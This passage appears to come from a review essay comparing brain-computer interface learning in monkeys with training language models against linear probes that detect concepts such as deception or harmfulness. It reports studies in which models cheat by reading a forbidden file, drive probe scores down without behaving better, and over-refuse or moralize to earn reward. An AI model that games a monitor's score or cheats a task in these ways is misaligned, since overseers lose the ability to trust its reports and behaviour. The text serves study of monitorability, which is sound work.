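This is weak evidence about what reward does to tuning, mainly because of the feedback. The screen showed only a letter for the finger the BCI had chosen 1.5 seconds after the cue. If her activity was barely closer to the ring finger's pattern than to the middle finger's on one attempt, and much closer on the next, she would have seen the same letter both times and could not have known that the second attempt was better. The monkeys that controlled a cursor, by contrast, could see it move faster or straighter while they were still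 producing the activity.

The experimenters also refitted the classifier at the start of every session, which left little pressure on her patterns to change. She had taken part in BCI experiments before, so the first of the ten sessions was not a true baseline. The result shows that practice alone doesn't make finger patterns in this area drift apart, but not whether rewarding her for separating them would.

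### What each study says about "function"

The two studies by Ganguly and his colleagues bear most directly on one of the four meanings of "keeps its function", tuning in ordinary behaviour, because their monkeys went on reaching between BCI sessions. Most of the neurons they followed seem to have kept their function in this sense. The recordings also bear on what a neuron's firing goes with while the reward is on offer. This did change for many neurons, which fired most for different targets than they did in reaching.

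In the study by Losey and colleagues, monkeys worked for reward in all three parts of the session, and no part involved moving the arm. The results give a reason to look for small lasting changes in ordinary tuning, but the study did not measure that tuning. The finger study also covered activity during the task, and it found that each pattern still accompanied an attempt to move the same finger.

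None of these experiments tested how the neurons affect the body, such as whether their spikes have the same effect on the spinal cord as before.

Redundancy makes it harder to determine what the firing signals to the rest of the brain. When two neurons' firing rates change from (5, 5) to (8, 2), a decoder that adds them gives the same output. But another part of the brain might respond to the difference between the rates, which has gone from 0 to 6. That area would receive a new signal even though the cursor, and perhaps the arm, moved just as before. It could adjust to the change, or it could respond to the signal as it always has, as if something else were happening. To tell which, an experimenter would have to record in both areas at once, before and after the training.

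## What carries over to artificial networks rewarded on their own readout

Engineers can record the activity of every unit in an artificial network, train the network, and then give the old and new versions the same inputs to see what has changed. This comparison is very hard to make in a brain. Engineers can also decide how the reward acts on the network's connections, which no experimenter can do with a monkey.

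### The probe as a decoder

An artificial network passes an input, such as a text, through a series of layers. Each layer produces a list of numbers called activations, the counterpart of firing rates. A probe is a small classifier that estimates from the activations in one layer whether a concept, such as deception, is present. Many probes are linear, so they have the same form as a decoder with one output:

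y = w · h + b

Here h is the vector of activations, w is a vector with one weight per unit, b is a constant, and y is the score.

| Animal experiment | Artificial network |
|---|---|
| Firing rates of the recorded neurons | Activations in one layer |
| Decoder | Probe |
| Readout, such as cursor velocity | Probe score |
| Tuning: how firing varies with movement | How the probe score varies with the concept |
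| Food or juice | Reward used in training |

Engineers fit a probe to labelled examples, much as experimenters fit a decoder to recorded arm movements. Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, point out that a probe that predicts a concept in many contexts shows only that the activations contain information about that concept. To show that the network uses this information, one has to change the activations and see whether the behaviour changes. Fetz and Finocchio likewise distinguished a cell's correlation with a muscle from its effect on that muscle.

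Many of the network experiments reward a low score because the probe detects something unwanted, such as deception. For a linear probe, this is the same problem as rewarding a high score, with the signs reversed. It matters whether the network becomes less deceptive or only its deception score falls.

### One gradient step

Artificial networks usually learn by following a gradient, which gives the effect of a small change in each connection on the quantity to be improved. Take a network with a single layer, h = Wx, and the readout y = w · h. The gradient of y with respect to W is the table w xᵀ, whose entry in row i and column j is wᵢxⱼ. A training step of size η therefore adds η w xᵀ to W. For any other input x′, the same step raises the readout by

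η |w|² (x · x′)

The increase depends on how much x′ overlaps with the training input, and nothing in the formula refers to the concept.

Suppose each text has two features. The first is 1 if the text is honest, the second is 1 if it is about law, and each is 0 otherwise. Let W start as the identity matrix, and let w = (1, 0). The score then equals the first feature, so the probe detects honesty perfectly. If we then train the network to raise the score on an honest legal text, x = (1, 1), with η = 0.5, each step adds 0.5 to both entries in the first row of W.

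| Text | Before | After one step | After two steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest, about law | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Honest, not about law | 1 | 1.5 | 2 |
| Dishonest, about law | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Dishonest, not about law | 0 | 0 | 0 |

After two steps, a dishonest legal text scores as high as any honest text did before. The gap between honest and dishonest legal texts has doubled, so the score still distinguishes them, but an engineer who kept the old threshold would accept both. If the training text had been dishonest, (0, 1), two steps would also have raised its score from 0 to 1, and the whole reward would have come from the legal topic.

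A learner that can only choose its inputs, as in re-aiming, can't do this. With W fixed at its starting values, only honest texts score 1, so the learner has to produce honest texts. But this works only as well as the original probe does. If the score had been the first feature plus 0.4 times the second, and the learner could make a text three times as legalistic, a dishonest text would score 1.2. The learner can exploit mistakes the probe already makes, but it can't create new ones by changing W.

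A language model can learn in both ways at once. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) separates the gradient of a probe-based reward into two parts. One makes the model more likely to write texts that score well, and the other changes the score that a given text receives. Engineers can remove the second part by treating the score as a fixed number when computing the gradient. What remains resembles re-aiming, because the model increases its reward by writing something different. The resemblance is imperfect because training still changes the network's connections, which can shift the score of a given text as a side effect.

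### Whether gradient learning resembles animal learning

*Neural manifold under plasticity in a goal driven learning behaviour* describes a simulation of the experiment by Sadtler and colleagues, in which monkeys learned decoders inside the intrinsic manifold much better than those outside it. To change its connections, the simulated network had to convert an error in the cursor's velocity into a separate correction for each unit. When the researchers used the decoder to calculate the correct conversion and gave it to the network, the network learned both kinds of decoder equally well, and its connections changed by similar amounts in both cases.

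The network showed the monkeys' difficulty only when the corrections were worse. Moderate noise in the conversion hurt learning outside the manifold more than inside it, as did sending corrections to only some of the units. The researchers then had the network estimate the conversion from its own activity and the cursor's movements. Six attempts gave almost as good an estimate as fifty for decoders inside the manifold, but the estimate failed for decoders outside it because it mostly reflected the network's strongest activity patterns, which contributed little to the new readout. Learning inside the manifold was also consistent with reassociation, as it had been in the monkeys.

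This matters for probes because backpropagation computes the exact correction for every unit in an artificial network. If monkeys keep to their existing repertoire of activity patterns partly because their brains can't compute these corrections, there is little reason to expect a network trained with the gradient to be limited in the same way.

Daie and colleagues also used backpropagation to train the two models they compared with their mice. In the model whose internal connections could change, most of the change was in connections onto the rewarded unit. In the mice, by contrast, the connections that strengthened mainly involved neurons active before the trial began. Gradient learning therefore reproduced the selective change in activity but not where the connections changed. A real brain might still roughly follow the gradient. *Three-factor gradient-ascent approximation explains local-circuit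 plasticity during BCI learning* (Aitken, Rozsa and colleagues, 2025) proposes a rule for the motor cortex that would do this. Three-factor rules typically combine the activity of the two connected neurons with a third signal, such as reward.

A model can also reproduce an animal result because its designers built in the necessary limit. A reviewer of *A theory of brain-computer interface learning via low-dimensional control*, the mathematical account of re-aiming, noted that the model's success inside the manifold and failure outside it are to be expected given its assumptions. *Identifying cortical learning algorithms using brain machine interfaces* (2025) compares several learning methods with data from monkeys and finds that a combination fits better than any single method, though it leaves some of the change in activity unexplained.

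### Neurofeedback without any training

Some experiments give language models neurofeedback in the prompt, without changing their connections. In *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control*, Ji-An, Xiong and colleagues (2025) showed models up to 256 sentences, each labeled 0 or 1. The label depended on the model's activations along one chosen direction. This was either the direction that best separated moral from immoral sentences or one of the principal components, which are directions ranked by how much of the variation in activity they account for.

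The models could often predict the label of a new sentence. They did best with the moral direction, and better with the high-ranking components than with the low-ranking ones, though their accuracy was well below what the activations would have allowed. When the researchers asked them to write a sentence that would receive a given label, their activations shifted toward that label, again most strongly along the moral direction. The largest model could push its activations beyond their usual range. The shift was much smaller when the researchers supplied the sentence. Ji-An and colleagues liken the small set of controllable directions to the intrinsic manifold.

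However, a model might succeed at the writing task without any access to its activations. After reading examples in which kind acts have the label 1, it can write about another kind act. Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues (2026) raise this objection in *In-Context Neurofeedback*. They also question the version with supplied sentences, because the model's activations while processing a supplied sentence might reflect the one it would otherwise have written. Similarly, the monkey in Fetz and Finocchio's experiment might have fired its biceps cell by preparing a movement and holding it back.

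Aoki and colleagues therefore gave four models only a score after each turn, with no examples, and told them to repeat one fixed sentence for 50 turns. They tested both the probe score and the model's own description of the sentence in 60 combinations of model, layer and data, for a total of 120 tests. In 45 of these, rewarding opposite scores produced a significant difference in the expected direction. All the effects were small (under half a standard deviation for the probe score) and inconsistent across models.

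Baldelli, Kozierok and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Model In-Context Neurofeedback Reveals (Limited) Activation Control in LLMs*, separated the two explanations more directly by having one model write the sentences and scoring the activations of another. Sessions with random scores served as a control, much like sham neurofeedback. On a scale where 100 points spanned nearly the whole normal range, one model shifted its own score by 24 points, another by 11, and three others by no more than a point. But when the two successful models wrote for other models, they shifted those models' scores by similar amounts. When the sentence was fixed, seven of ten models showed no control, and the other three moved their scores by at most 2 points.

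When the connections are frozen, models change the readout almost entirely by changing the text, which is close to pure re-aiming. Most of the directions that Baldelli and colleagues used had no obvious meaning, so their experiment tests whether models can control a signal, not whether a concept changes with it.

### When the probe score enters training

Training can also change the relation between the text and the score. Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity*, used probes to make language models less toxic. The probes remained usable after training on preferences between pairs of texts, but not after supervised fine-tuning. In both cases, new probes fitted to the trained model detected toxicity accurately, so the information was still there even when the old probes no longer worked.

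Libon and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*, trained models by passing the gradient through a probe's score, and compared fixed probes with probes refitted during training. With a fixed probe, the training penalty fell to zero but the models kept complying with harmful requests, whereas their behaviour improved when the probes were refitted. In a separate experiment, the share of honest answers under pressure rose from 47 percent to 63 percent with one linear probe, and to 75 percent with a set of them. After training, a new linear probe could still detect harmfulness or dishonesty about as well as before.

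The improvement didn't always take the intended form. When asked for a tutorial on making a bomb, one trained model gave a recipe for a "bomb" chicken dish. Fewer than about 1% of answers to harmful requests were explicit refusals, and many were garbled. The probe's score had specified what to avoid but not what a good answer would be. In the honesty experiment, by contrast, the answers remained coherent and challenged false premises.

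Fel and colleagues used a number game to test the effect of passing the gradient through a probe score. The model had to reach a target number by arithmetic, but could cheat by opening a file it had been told not to read. Ordinary training raised cheating from about 15 percent of attempts to 100 percent within ten updates. When the researchers subtracted the probe score from the reward, cheating nearly disappeared and the model solved at least 96 percent of the problems honestly, whether or not the gradient passed through the score.

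The researchers gave each trained model the same stored texts and measured how well the original probe distinguished forbidden from permitted actions. In models trained with the gradient passing through the probe's score, its accuracy fell from 98 to 57 percent, where chance is 50. In the other models, it was between 87 and 90 percent. A new linear probe reached 97 to 98 percent in every case. A model's good behaviour therefore doesn't guarantee that the original probe still measures what it did before training.

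In another experiment, on harmful answers, Fel and colleagues measured how far the concept's direction had turned, defining it as the direction of the difference between the average activations for harmful and safe answers. In one model it turned by about 50 degrees, yet the original probe worked almost as well as before. This can happen because changes at right angles to a probe's weights don't affect its output. If the difference goes from (1, 0) to (1, 1.2), it turns by about 50 degrees, but a probe with weights (1, 0) still measures a difference of 1. A neuron's preferred direction could shift in the same way without spoiling a monkey's control of the cursor.

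### Differences that change the prediction

The gradient is the most important difference. A monkey gets juice and a view of the cursor, and may have some neuron-specific teaching signals, but it has no formula for how each synapse affects the readout. A network with the gradient has one, so its readout should lose its old relation to the concept more easily. If engineers treat the score as a plain number, with no gradient through it, we should expect something closer to re-aiming. The number game supports this, though the drop from 98 to about 88 percent shows that some drift remains when this path is blocked.

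More updates produce a larger change in the same direction. In the experiment on harmful answers, Fel and colleagues measured how often the original probe ranked a harmful answer above a safe one. When the gradient passed through the score, the rate fell from 87 percent to between 58 and 64 percent within 50 updates, and in one model to 30 percent after 400, so the probe was usually wrong. When the score acted only as a reward and came from a frozen copy of the original model, long training turned the answers into moralizing passages or repeated refusals, which earned good scores. The model was exploiting the readout through its choice of text. Monkeys also left their old patterns only after days of training, but there is no common scale for comparing updates with days of practice.

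The prediction can shift in either direction depending on what else uses the signal. A monkey keeps reaching and climbing between sessions, so a change that spoiled its ordinary movements would put it at a disadvantage. A network is penalized for a similar change only if its training tests the signal's other uses. Suppose another part of the small network uses the first unit to decide whether a text needs a warning. After one step, the unit's activity is 0.5 too high for dishonest legal texts. If training includes such texts and penalizes wrong warnings, it will push the activity back down. Otherwise, nothing corrects the error. Libon and colleagues added a penalty for changing the model's answers to ordinary requests, but that penalty doesn't protect the activations that produce the answers.

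A concept that the main task needs is also likely to stay in the network, but the original probe may no longer detect it. In a linear model, Fel and colleagues blocked the direction that carried an unwanted feature and kept training the network on its main task. Because the feature was useful for that task, the network immediately began to encode it along another direction. How fast this happened depended on how strongly the remaining errors correlated with the feature.

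Refitting the decoder has nearly opposite effects in the two settings. In a BCI, refitting usually makes success easier, so the person has less reason to change their brain activity. In a network, refitting a harmfulness probe to labelled examples lets it find where the network has moved the concept, so the move no longer earns the reward. This makes a real change in behaviour more likely. The original probe still lost accuracy in Fel and colleagues' experiment, whether or not they refitted the one used in training. Frequent refitting may also have a drawback, because in one small simulation it led the network to encode the feature in a form that a linear probe could barely detect, although a nonlinear probe still could.

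A fixed probe can still work in some cases. Libon and colleagues found that models could score well on a fixed probe without behaving better, but they let the gradient pass through its score. Fel and colleagues took a fixed direction from a frozen copy of the model and used its score only as a reward. Harmfulness on a scale from 0 to 1 fell from about 0.7 to 0.01, and the original probe still worked well. The trained models also refused 14 to 20 percent of safe requests, so part of the improvement came from general caution. The harmfulness experiments used models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and one training run per setting, and larger models may behave differently.

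### The case for and against lessons from biology

The best argument for the comparison is that the two problems share their mathematics. In both, many patterns of activity give the same readout and so earn the same reward, which means an animal or a network may earn it in a way the experimenter didn't intend. Some of the results are also similar. Monkeys with an altered decoder and language models with a score in the prompt both rely mostly on what they can already do when they can't change their connections or have little time to.

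The comparison has also improved the experiments. Random scores, fixed outputs and separate tests of behaviour have counterparts in work on brains, where researchers learned that a signal can rise for many reasons. Other controls could carry over too, such as the use of unrewarded neurons in a BCI to help distinguish a general change from one confined to the rewarded neurons. Unrewarded probes for related concepts could do the same for the rewarded direction in an artificial network, but engineers rarely report what happens to them.

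However, the animal results may reflect limits that artificial networks don't have. In the simulation of Sadtler and colleagues' experiment, exact corrections were enough to remove the advantage of decoders inside the manifold. An engineer who expects a network's repertoire to stay as stable as the monkeys' is relying on a restriction that backpropagation removes. Neuroscientists also disagree about what the animals do, so the lesson depends on which interpretation one accepts. Engineers also need the analogy less, because they can easily run the old probe on stored texts after training.

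Both arguments are reasons to use the biology to design tests rather than to predict their results. In a close counterpart to the animal experiments, researchers would reward a network for raising a probe's score for a harmless concept, such as politeness, and have people separately judge how polite its texts are. They would compare training with and without the gradient through the score, track several unrewarded probes, and then retrain the network on its ordinary tasks to see whether the old relation between score and concept returns.
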